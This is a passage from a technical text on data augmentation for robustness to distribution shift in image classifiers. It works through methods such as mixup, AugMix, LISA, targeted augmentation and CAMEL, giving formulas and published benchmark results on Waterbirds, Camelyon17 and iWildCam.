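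The most common alteration in image classification is the random resized crop. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, set out its steps for an image of $h \times w$ pixels:

1. Draw the share $s$ of the image's area to keep, uniformly between a lower limit and 100%. The usual lower limit is 8%.
2. Draw an aspect ratio $r$ between 3/4 and 4/3.
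3. Cut out a rectangle of $\sqrt{shwr} \times \sqrt{shw/r}$ pixels at a random position.
4. Resize the rectangle to the network's input size.

With a 400 × 400 image, $s = 8\%$ and $r = 1$, the crop is about 113 pixels on each side and may show a bird's head or a patch of lake. Training on such crops makes a model less sensitive to an object's size and position and to missing parts. This could help when a new wildlife camera stands closer to the path.

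A horizontal flip replaces a random half of the images with their mirror images, which removes any dependence on which way the animal faces. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It could address changes in lighting, or the differences in staining between hospitals in Camelyon17.

These alterations are so routine that "ERM" in a table of results often means ERM with crops and flips. Zhang and colleagues trained both the ERM and the mixup models with them on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so their comparison measures what mixup adds to standard augmentation.

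### Noise and erasing

Random noise adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel and keeps the label. For a linear model with squared loss, its average effect has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The noise therefore acts as a penalty on large weights, which limits how far a small change in the input can move the prediction. This suits a shift to a grainier sensor. The penalty is less promising against a new background, which changes thousands of pixels together, and could even make the predictor less robust. In the earlier maximum-margin example, a preference for small weights made the classifier rely on the shortcut.

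Erasing methods such as Cutout (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) blank out a square at a random position in the image. The model has to classify from what remains, so it can't depend on one part of the object. This resembles a shift in which branches more often hide part of an animal. Erasing is poorly suited to countering a background shortcut, because a square that completely covers a small bird will usually leave plenty of water visible.

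### RandAugment and AugMix

RandAugment, which Cubuk and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a list of 14 operations, including rotation, shearing, shifting and changes of contrast. For each image, it picks $N$ of them at random and applies them one after another, all at the same strength $M$. The developer tunes only $N$ and $M$. With $N = 2$, one image might be rotated and then sharpened, and the next shifted and then darkened. Developers hope that a long enough list will include something similar to the future distribution shift.

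Adding more operations to the list can also make models worse. *TrivialAugment*, a similar method, applies one randomly chosen operation to each image. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) tested it on medical scans after sorting the operations into effective, ineffective and harmful, compared with training without augmentation. Using only the most effective operations gave the best models, and performance declined gradually as the others were added.

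AugMix, from Hendrycks and colleagues in 2019, tries to get variety without moving too far from the original. It makes three copies of an image $x$, puts each through its own random chain of one to three operations $T_k$, and averages everything:

$$\tilde x = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\, T_k(x),$$

where the weights $w_k$ are random and add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. All the ingredients come from one image, so the label stays the same. AugMix also adds a penalty to the loss when the predicted probabilities differ between the original and two such mixtures, which imposes smoothness more directly than training on the mixtures alone. The natural target is a shift in image quality, such as blur, compression or fog.

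### mixup

mixup blends two different training examples, labels included:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

Suppose $x_i$ is a waterbird with label $(1, 0)$, $x_j$ is a landbird with label $(0, 1)$, and $\lambda = 0.7$. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the first image and 100 in the second, its brightness in the blend is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The blended label is $(0.7, 0.3)$. With the usual logarithmic loss, a model that predicts "waterbird" with probability 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, and one that predicts it with probability 0.99 has a loss of 1.39. Mixup therefore penalizes confident predictions on blends and encourages predictions to change linearly between training examples.

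The program draws $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the method approaches ERM. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one image makes up at least 90% of the mix in about two thirds of blends. Zhang and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 helped on ImageNet, while large values led to underfitting.

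Mixup reduced one network's test error from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. Blending only images with the same label didn't produce these gains. These results are all in-distribution, however. The argument for robustness is that a model whose predictions change linearly between training examples will behave less erratically just outside the training data. This is plausible for small shifts but gives little reason to expect robustness to large ones.

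Plain mixup is also unlikely to help much against shortcuts. Let $a$ be an attribute that blends linearly, such as the average blueness of an image. For pairs drawn independently, mixup multiplies the covariance of $a$ and the label $y$ by $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2]$ and both variances by the same factor, so the correlation between blueness and label stays the same. Changing it requires a rule for choosing which pairs to blend.

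*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) compares ERM, mixup, Group DRO and two methods that penalise features whose relation to the label varies across domains, after randomly giving 10% or 25% of training examples a wrong label. On four image benchmarks with unseen domains, mixup consistently came first and ERM followed closely. For example, on OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, mixup scored 63.9% and ERM 62.2% with 10% wrong labels.

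Under subpopulation shift, the rankings varied. On Waterbirds, mixup had the highest worst-group accuracy of the five methods with clean labels (88.0%, against 86.7% for ERM) but the lowest with 10% wrong labels (56.9%, against 61.4% for ERM). Qiao and Low tested Waterbirds and CelebA with two ways of dividing the training data into environments, each with and without wrong labels, and mixup did worse than ERM in seven of the eight comparisons. Several of the gaps are no larger than the reported uncertainty, so the results suggest only that mixup didn't reliably help rare groups. Qiao and Low also chose hyperparameters using validation data from the test distribution, which a developer facing an unknown domain wouldn't have.

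The poor results with wrong labels contrast with those of Zhang and colleagues, who replaced half of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and ended training with a test error of 44.6% for ERM and 12.7% for mixup. The difference may arise because they used $\alpha = 32$, which makes nearly every example an even blend, and measured average error rather than error on the worst group.

### Adversarial augmentation

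Instead of drawing alterations at random, one can search for those that the current model handles worst. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from a single training domain $P_{\text{train}}$ and aim to minimise the worst risk over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of it:

$$\min_\theta \sup_{P:\, D(P,\, P_{\text{train}}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta; (x, y))\big],$$

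where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. They measure distance in the network's last hidden layer, whose output for an image $x$ is a list of features $g(x)$. Two images can then differ in almost every pixel and still count as close. Adding colour to a greyscale picture is their example.

Searching over all distributions isn't feasible, so they replace the limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance. The problem then splits into a separate search for each training image $x_0$ with label $y_0$:

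$$x' = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \ell(\theta; (x, y_0)) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert g(x) - g(x_0)\rVert^2 \Big\}.$$

The first term rewards an image that the model gets wrong, and the second charges for moving its features. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the network for a while on the current data.
2. Copy each training image and change its pixels by gradient ascent, in steps that increase the expression in braces.
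3. Add the altered copies to the training data with their original labels.
4. Repeat a fixed number of times, then train on the enlarged dataset.

The method moves an image further when the model is less confident in its correct class, as a small example shows. Suppose the only feature is a number $z$, which is also the model's score for the correct class, with loss $\log(1 + e^{-z})$ and $\gamma = 1$. An image with $z = 0$, on the boundary between the classes, moves to −0.66, where the model misclassifies it. An image with $z = 2$, which the model classifies with some confidence, moves only to 1.87. For large $\gamma$, the shift in features is roughly the gradient of the loss divided by $\gamma$, so the method resembles a penalty on steep gradients and makes the model smooth in the directions where its loss rises fastest.

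This property is attractive if the model relies on a shortcut, because the search should then tend to alter the shortcut. However, the search does not check that the altered image still matches its label. The method assigns infinite cost to changing the label, so the label stays the same however much the image changes. If $\gamma$ is too low, the altered copy of a waterbird may look like a landbird but still be labeled a waterbird.

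The right $\gamma$ depends on the size of the future shift, which is unknown. Volpi and colleagues therefore train several models with different values of $\gamma$ and, for each test image, use the model with the most confident prediction. They report better accuracy on unseen domains in digit recognition and in scene segmentation across seasons and weather conditions. A later version, *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021), generates several artificial domains that must differ from the original, again limiting their distance from it in feature space.

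### When a perturbation changes the label

Whether an alteration preserves the label depends on the task. Applying colour jitter to dSprites images is harmless if the task is to name the shape, but the same jitter on the same images ruins training if the task is to name the colour. A "general-purpose" list of operations therefore relies on an assumption about which tasks it will be used for.

Data augmentation can reduce accuracy even when the labels are corrected to match the transformed inputs. In *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell handwritten 6s from 9s. They added copies rotated by 180 degrees and swapped the copies' labels, since an upside-down 6 is a 9. They then tested the network on digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. Ordinary training on the enlarged dataset generally did worse than ERM without the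 copies, even on upright digits, possibly because the half-turns didn't help the network handle smaller rotations.

What did help at large rotations was an extra penalty on the difference between the losses of an original $z$ and its copy $\tilde z$:

$$\lambda\left(\sqrt{\ell(z;\theta)} - \sqrt{\ell(\tilde z;\theta)}\right)^2.$$

Huang and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, and this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the mixing weight in mixup. The penalty requires the model to do equally well on both images. Requiring equal predictions would be wrong, since the correct answers for the two images differ.

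### Harm to particular classes

Even within one dataset, a crop can preserve the label of one class and destroy that of another. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) tested six pretrained networks on crops of ImageNet photographs. For some classes, the networks still recognised the object when only 8% of the image remained, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%.

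Training networks with increasingly strong crops raised their average accuracy but reduced accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%, in results averaged over 20 runs. The loss of accuracy on individual classes also carried over to new tasks. When a network trained on ImageNet with random crops was transferred to iNaturalist, a dataset of 10,000 species, its accuracy on one class was 30%, compared with 70% without the crops.

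Such harm is more common with some architectures than others. Using a statistical test at 95% confidence, Balestriero and colleagues identified 4.5% of ImageNet classes as not benefiting from crops with a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, but only 0.1% with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. Weight decay also affected classes unequally, even though it shrinks the weights and doesn't change the images, so altered labels can't be the whole explanation.

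Kirichenko and colleagues then showed that much of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Many photographs have more than one reasonable label, but the original dataset accepts only one. Strong crops lowered accuracy on the 50 most affected classes by an average of 5 points under the original labels, but by 1 point under a set of labels in which human annotators had accepted every plausible answer. Under the second set, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest crops.

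Some real harm remained because cropping can make images of one class look like images of another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, yet it keeps the label "car". The network will then predict "car" for any kind of image that arises more often from cropped cars than from pictures of wheels. Among the confusions that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, about 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% were between near-synonyms, and the remaining 10% were between classes with no obvious connection, such as bath towel and pillow.

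This suggests a different remedy from the one that Balestriero and colleagues had tried, which was to stop cropping the classes that suffered. If "wheel" suffers, the crops to weaken are those of "car". Kirichenko and colleagues compared the options on a ResNet-50:

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
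| Mild crops for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for classes that suffer | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted crops for 50 classes that attract false predictions | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Using milder crops only for the classes that strong crops had harmed reduced accuracy on those classes much further, presumably because the network was then trained on close-ups of wheels labelled "car" and few labelled "wheel". Adjusting the crops of the classes that attracted false predictions recovered nearly half of the gap between strong and mild crops and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points.

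Kirichenko and colleagues found that RandAugment, colour jitter and mixup produce confusions similar to those seen with crops. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extended the finding to methods that blend images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports results on five datasets for a training method that limits how much augmentation widens the range of accuracy across classes.

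The evidence from 2026 is more limited and less direct. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) found that the best way to generate synthetic patient records depended on the size of the class, but these are new records rather than altered images. *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) reports that test accuracy on chest X-rays fell as the share of altered images grew. It used only 600 original images, so the result justifies little more than checking the effect of altered images when a dataset is small.

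### Does staying close to the original image explain robustness?

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose a single explanation for why many augmentations help. Their condition is that the altered copies of an image $x$ fill a small ball around it. For some radius $r > 0$, the probability density of the copies must satisfy

$$p(\tilde x \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{whenever } \lVert \tilde x - x\rVert \le r.$$

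A model that fits all these copies has a low loss throughout the ball. Yoo and Yoon prove that a small change to the input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the network's weights. The loss therefore also stays low when the weights change slightly, which is called a flat minimum. Earlier theory links flat minima to a smaller gap between training error and error on new data.

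The theorem that covers shifted data bounds the error on the new domain by the sum of three terms: the training error on the augmented data, a complexity term that shrinks as the ball grows, and half of a divergence between the original training domain and the new one. Augmentation doesn't change the last term. If the two domains have no images in common, as with photographs and sketches, that term equals 1, so the bound exceeds 1 and any error rate satisfies it. The theory may therefore be informative about slight corruption of familiar images, but it can't explain success on a new style.

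The experiments include three methods that are new here. PixMix blends photographs with fractals and similar patterns, DeepAugment passes them through an image-to-image network with randomly distorted weights, and style augmentation repaints them in random artistic styles. Yoo and Yoon measured how many altered images lie within a given distance of the original, which is easier to check than whether they fill the ball in every direction. Some of their results are:

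| Method | CIFAR-100 copies within distance 0.1 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 | PACS accuracy | OfficeHome accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | n/a | 59.1% | 79.8% | 68.2% |
| AugMix | 2.02% | 42.6% | 82.1% (+2.3) | 68.5% (+0.3) |
| RandAugment | 0.61% | 46.6% | 83.4% (+3.6) | 67.4% (−0.8) |
| PixMix | 0.12% | 35.1% | 79.5% (−0.3) | 63.7% (−4.5) |
| DeepAugment | 0.00% | 62.3% | 64.4% (−15.4) | 44.7% (−23.5) |
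| Style augmentation | 0.00% | 70.9% | 83.7% (+3.9) | 64.5% (−3.7) |

On corrupted images, the three methods that produce some nearby copies beat ERM, and the two that produce none don't. DeepAugment further supports the idea, because on ImageNet, where it does produce nearby copies, it reduced corruption error by 12.7 points. Yoo and Yoon also claim that denser coverage brings a larger gain, but PixMix has far fewer nearby copies than AugMix and a lower error, which contradicts this claim.

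The explanation fits domain shift much less well. Yoo and Yoon write that style augmentation produces no nearby samples and "yields no robustness gains", but it has the highest PACS accuracy in their results. Its 0.3-point lead over RandAugment may be chance, since each figure is an average of three runs, but its 3.9-point gain over ERM is hard to dismiss. PixMix, which does produce nearby samples, gained nothing on PACS and lost 4.5 points on OfficeHome.

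Repainting the training images imitates the change of style that PACS tests, but this can't fully explain the PACS result. OfficeHome also includes paintings and clip art, and the same method scored 3.7 points below ERM there. Perhaps repainting destroys details that matter more for telling apart OfficeHome's 65 kinds of object than for the seven classes in PACS.

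## Can augmentation be designed for a particular shift?

Repainting photographs in random styles makes sense for a model that will classify drawings, because the style will change but the shapes of the objects won't. For any shift that a developer can describe in advance, the augmentation should likewise vary the attributes that will change and preserve the core features.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, state this as a condition on how images arise. Suppose two sets of factors, $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{other}}$, determine an image, and

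$$P(y \mid z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{other}}) = P(y \mid z_{\text{core}}).$$

A developer can then replace $z_{\text{other}}$ with the corresponding factors of another image and keep the label. For a smile detector, $z_{\text{other}}$ might include make-up and lighting. Finding such a split is hard because, as Gowal and colleagues admit, people don't always know which variations should affect the label.

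### How much randomising is enough?

In the two-cue example, replacing the shortcut with a coin flip in a share $q$ of the training examples has the same effect as drawing that share from a domain where the shortcut is uninformative. The shortcut's agreement with the label falls to $0.95 - 0.45q$, and the best predictor switches to the core cue once $q$ exceeds about 22%.

Now suppose the augmentation replaces both cues with coin flips at the same rate $q$. The core cue's agreement falls to $0.85 - 0.35q$, but the shortcut still leads by $0.10(1-q)$. The best predictor therefore never switches to the core cue, and at $q = 1$ both cues are useless. Blurring an entire photograph is a bit like this, since it damages the bird along with the background.

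An augmentation can still work if it partly damages the core cue. If it randomises the shortcut in half of the examples, the model switches to relying on the core cue as long as the augmentation randomises that cue in fewer than 36% of them.

This arithmetic assumes that the model can't tell altered images from originals. If pasted birds have visible edges, a flexible network could rely on the core cue in pasted images and on the shortcut in all others. Images in deployment have no pasted edges, so the network would rely on the shortcut there too.

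### Choosing which images to blend

Plain mixup leaves the correlation between background and label unchanged because it pairs images at random. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, choose the pairs instead. For each batch of training images, their method, LISA, picks one of two rules at random:

- **Same label, different domain.** Blend a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land, and keep the label "waterbird".
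- **Same domain, different label.** Blend a waterbird on water with a landbird on water, and blend the labels in the same proportions.

(In Waterbirds, the "domain" is the background.)

The same-label rule works because it makes the amount of water in a blended background independent of the label, even though 95% of the waterbirds were originally on water. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the first image, drawn from a distribution symmetric around 1/2. The share of water in the blended background is $\lambda$ if the first image has water and $1-\lambda$ if it has land, and these two quantities have the same distribution. The same-domain rule has a similar effect, because on either background the blended labels average half waterbird and half landbird.

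Yao and colleagues compared LISA with ERM and other methods on four datasets with subpopulation shift, running each experiment three times. Coloured MNIST, which is new here, asks whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and 80% of the training digits in each class share a colour. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
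| ERM with rare groups upweighted | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| mixup with rare groups upweighted | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

Most of LISA's large lead over ERM doesn't depend on blending. On Waterbirds, upweighting alone achieves 24.3 of LISA's 25.5-point gain. LISA also upweights rare groups implicitly, because its same-label rule pairs every waterbird on water with one of the 56 waterbirds on land. The fairest comparison is probably with upweighted mixup, which LISA beats by 1.3 to 6.5 points.

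LISA beat ERM on five datasets with unseen domains, by between 0.9 points (Amazon reviews) and 6.8 points (Camelyon17). But the Camelyon17 scores varied by about 6.5 points between runs, and blending images with the same label from the same hospital was enough to beat ERM by 5.2 points. Yao and colleagues ignored the domain labels on three of the five datasets because domain and label were only weakly associated.

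LISA's lead over ERM grew with the size of the shift. On MetaShift, which contains images of cats and dogs in different surroundings, it rose from 1.2 to 4.3 points as the training backgrounds became less similar to the test backgrounds. But the output of LISA models still contained information about the domain. A simple classifier could use it to infer the background of a Waterbirds image 90% of the time, compared with 95% for ERM.

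### Weighting the blends

Han, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *UMIX*, pair images at random, as in mixup, and weight the loss instead. This removes the need for group labels in the training data. They first train a model by ERM and record the share $u_i$ of later passes through the data in which it misclassifies image $i$. The image gets the weight $w_i = \eta u_i + 1$, where the developer chooses $\eta$, and the loss on a blend $\tilde x$ of images $i$ and $j$ is

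$$w_i\,\lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde x), y_i) + w_j\,(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(\tilde x), y_j).$$

Suppose $\eta = 10$ and the model misclassifies one waterbird on land in 80% of passes but never misclassifies one landbird. The waterbird then has a weight of 9 and the landbird a weight of 1. In a blend that is 30% waterbird, the two loss terms have weights of 2.7 and 0.7. The loss is lowest when the model predicts "waterbird" with probability 79%, whereas plain mixup would set the target at 30%.

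Blending is meant to stop a large network from memorising the heavily weighted images, because the blends differ each time. Han and colleagues report that UMIX consistently outperformed earlier methods that use no group labels. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to set weights from group sizes when the developer has group labels.

The weakness is that a model may misclassify an image either because the image is rare or because its label is wrong. Han and colleagues assume that the training labels contain no noise, since telling mislabeled images from rare ones is usually intractable. This assumption is worrying because plain mixup did poorly on Waterbirds when Qiao and Low corrupted 10% of the labels.

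### Keeping the domain features that help

Some attributes differ between domains and still help prediction in new ones. For example, a leafy Guatemalan forest behind an animal makes it very unlikely that the animal is an African elephant. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, therefore divide the features of an image in two ways:

| | Similar in every domain | Varies between domains |
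|---|---|---|
| Bears on the label | The animal | Habitat |
| Doesn't bear on the label | Which way the animal faces | Whether there are two trees or three |

In wildlife photos, generic augmentation, such as flipping, varies only features like the direction the animal faces. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises the whole background, including the habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises incidental background details, such as the number of trees, but keeps the habitat.

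Gao and colleagues compare these options in a linear model. Each domain $d$ has a list of habitat values $\mu^{(d)}_{\text{hab}}$ and a list of incidental values, all drawn independently with variance $\tau^2$. An image shows these values with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The label is a number,

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}\cdot x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{hab}}\cdot \mu^{(d)}_{\text{hab}} + \text{noise},$$

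so the incidental values don't affect it. The model is trained by least squares on $D$ domains, with unlimited data from each. Let $p_{\text{hab}}$ be the number of habitat values, $p$ the number of habitat and incidental values together, and $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$, which they assume is greater than 1.

The quantity of interest is the excess risk, meaning the expected squared error on new domains beyond that of the best linear model. Ignoring the habitat completely gives an excess risk of

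$$K = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{hab}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

The right-hand column below applies the theorems to 5 habitat values, 500 incidental values, $\gamma^2 = 10$ and 250 training domains:

| Augmentation | Expected excess risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | At least $K(1 - D/p)$ when $D < p$ | At least $0.50K$ |
| Domain-invariant | $K$ for any number of domains | $K$ |
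| Targeted | Shrinks roughly as $\log D/D$ | At most $0.034K$ |

The exact bound for targeted augmentation is

$$K\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2(p_{\text{hab}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{hab}})}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right),$$

for any $r$ between 0 and 1 such that $D > 2(p_{\text{hab}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{hab}})/(1-r)^2$. The example uses $r = 0.3$.

Without augmentation, 250 cameras are too few to separate the effects of 505 background features. The incidental details identify each camera, so the model can partly infer the habitat from them, but this inference fails at a new camera. Once augmentation randomises the incidental details, the model only has to learn the effects of five habitat values from the 250 cameras.

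The ranking of the other options is less certain. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did reduce the error, and domain-invariant augmentation outperformed both generic augmentation and no augmentation when there were few domains.

Gao and colleagues then designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real datasets and tested it on domains absent from training. They built one of these datasets, BirdCalls, from recordings of 31 bird species, which the model receives as spectrograms (images of sound frequencies over time). The comparison methods included RandAugment, mixup, LISA and several methods that penalise differences between domains.

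| Dataset | Training domains | Targeted augmentation | Best competitor | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 243 cameras | Paste the animal onto a background from a camera that also recorded its species | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | Vary the colours of the two tissue stains | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls | 9 microphones | Paste the call onto a recording from the same region and vary the spectrogram's colours | 31.8% | 37.8% |

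The Camelyon17 scores are accuracies. The others are macro F1 scores. Macro F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications of each species, then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

The gains of 3.2 to 15.2 points are relative to the best competitor in each case. Compared with ERM without augmentation, targeted augmentation gained 6.3 points on iWildCam and 10.0 on BirdCalls.

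However, gains can be much smaller when the starting model is better. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, which was pretrained to match images with captions. Its score on Camelyon17 rose from 96.0% without augmentation to 97.1% with stain variation. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation raised its score from 43.5% to 45.5%.

### Translating an image into another group

Copying and pasting requires an outline of the object, and some attributes, such as a person's apparent gender, can't be cut out of a photograph. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) uses the training data to learn how to alter images. Its method, CAMEL, trains a CycleGAN for each pair of groups in the same class, such as blond women and blond men.

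A CycleGAN contains two networks that translate images between two groups, one in each direction. Training pushes each network to produce images that a separate network can't distinguish from real images of the target group. It also penalises any difference between an original image and the result of translating it there and back, which discourages changes unrelated to the group.

With these translators, CAMEL creates a version of each training image for every group in its class. The classifier then minimises the loss of the worst group in each class, averaged over classes, plus a penalty on inconsistent predictions. The main part of the penalty is

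$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x_z)\,\|\,\bar f\,\big),$$

where $\tilde x_z$ is the version of the image for group $z$, $\bar f$ is the average of the $k$ predictions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 on the water version of an image and 0.3 on the land version, the penalty is 0.21. If it gives 0.6 on both, the penalty is zero. Another term keeps the prediction for the original image close to $\bar f$, so that the classifier ignores artefacts of the translation.

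Goel and colleagues tested CAMEL against ERM and group-robust training on four image datasets. On handwritten digits, CelebA and Waterbirds, it reduced worst-group error by up to 33% relative to the best baseline. On photographs of skin lesions, where trained models tend to associate coloured bandages with benign lesions, it raised worst-group accuracy by 11.7 points over a group-robust baseline. These baselines already use group labels, so the gains are more impressive than equal gains over ERM would be.

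The translations account for only part of the improvement. Replacing the CycleGAN with standard augmentations widened the gap between groups by 3.35 points. The theoretical guarantee also depends on good translations, because the bound on how much predictions depend on the group includes the CycleGAN's loss. This could be a serious limitation for rare groups, since a translator for Waterbirds can learn from only 56 real examples of waterbirds on land. Even so, Wiles and colleagues later found CycleGAN translation effective across several controlled shifts.

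Gowal and colleagues run an adversarial search over variation learned by StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces whose fine-scale settings mostly control the colour scheme. For each training face, they look for settings from other faces that make the current classifier do worst. The method resembles that of Volpi and colleagues, but searches only over attributes that shouldn't affect the label. It reduced the error rate of a smile detector by 21%.

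### Generating images for rare groups

Generative models can also create new images for a rare group from scratch. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, do this without group labels:

1. Compute features of the training images with CLIP, and cluster the images within each class.
2. Add a new word for each cluster to the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and fine-tune the model on prompts that combine the class name with the cluster's word.
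3. Merge clusters whose words have become very similar.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, drawing more from small clusters than from large ones.
5. Train a classifier by ERM on the real and generated images together.
6. Generate a second, smaller set with equal numbers from each merged cluster, and retrain only the classifier's last layer on it.

The hope is that some of the small clusters correspond to rare groups. In Waterbirds, for example, Luo and colleagues found clusters of only 25 images in which the bird and background didn't match. Their worst-group accuracies show what each part of the method adds:

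| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| ERM with images from the unmodified generator | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| ERM with images for small clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| ERM with only the last layer retrained on generated images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Adding generic images didn't reliably help, perhaps because image generators usually place waterbirds on water. Adding images for small clusters raised scores by 4.3 to 6.1 points, but these comparisons used a single random seed, and ERM's score on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across runs. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA came from retraining the last layer.

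The retraining figures also come from the best of three sizes of generated set. With the smallest, the Waterbirds score was 84.1% instead of 88.6%. On CelebA, Luo and colleagues report a score of 82.6% with their generated set and 62.8% with a set of real images balanced by hand. However, they left out the repeated subsampling normally used when retraining on real images, and the published score with it is 88.3%.

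### Do the gains measure the designer's knowledge?

Varying stain colours works on Camelyon17 because people already knew that staining differs between hospitals. One could object that a comparison with ERM then measures the value of this knowledge, and says little about how the method would do under a shift that nobody expected. The objection applies to some designs more than others, because they require different things of the developer:

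| Method | Labels or annotations | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | Domain labels in most uses | Which attribute to treat as the domain |
| UMIX | No group labels in training | That hard images are rare and not mislabelled |
| Targeted augmentation | Animal outlines and camera identities for iWildCam, none for stain variation | Which domain features bear on the label |
| CAMEL | A group label for every training image | Which groups should get the same prediction |
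| SAGE | Class labels only | That small clusters correspond to groups at risk |

Gao and colleagues largely accept the point about knowledge and treat it as an advantage. They argue that when there are too few training domains to determine the answer, prior knowledge supplies the missing structure. This seems right, but it means targeted augmentation depends on what the developer knows, so it isn't a training method that anyone can apply to a new dataset and expect to beat ERM.

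The knowledge needed to design an augmentation can come from the training data. In Camelyon17, slides from the three training hospitals differ visibly in colour, and Gao and colleagues show that a model could use colour to separate the classes in training. A developer could therefore have chosen to augment with stain variation without seeing a slide from the test hospital.

The knowledge doesn't always have to be precise, either. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, ignoring habitat, the iWildCam score fell from 36.5% to 34.7%, still well above the 30.2% for ERM without augmentation. Pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region scored 33.7%, compared with 37.8% for the targeted version and 27.8% for ERM. Using only the knowledge that the object matters more than its background therefore achieved 71% of the targeted version's gain over ERM on iWildCam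 and 59% on BirdCalls. These results also suggest that randomising the whole background works better than the linear theory predicts.

Methods that require less judgement can still involve hidden choices. Luo and colleagues describe SAGE as free of prior knowledge, but they rely on two models pretrained on huge image collections and set the threshold for merging clusters separately for each dataset. A developer without group labels would have no obvious way to choose that threshold. The clusters also matched the known attributes better on CelebA (98% purity) than on MetaShift (72%).

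Augmentation designed for the wrong shift can make a model less accurate than ERM would. In the two-cue example, if the 95% cue stays reliable in every domain, randomising it in half of the training examples lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% in all of them.

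## How is a method compared fairly with ERM?

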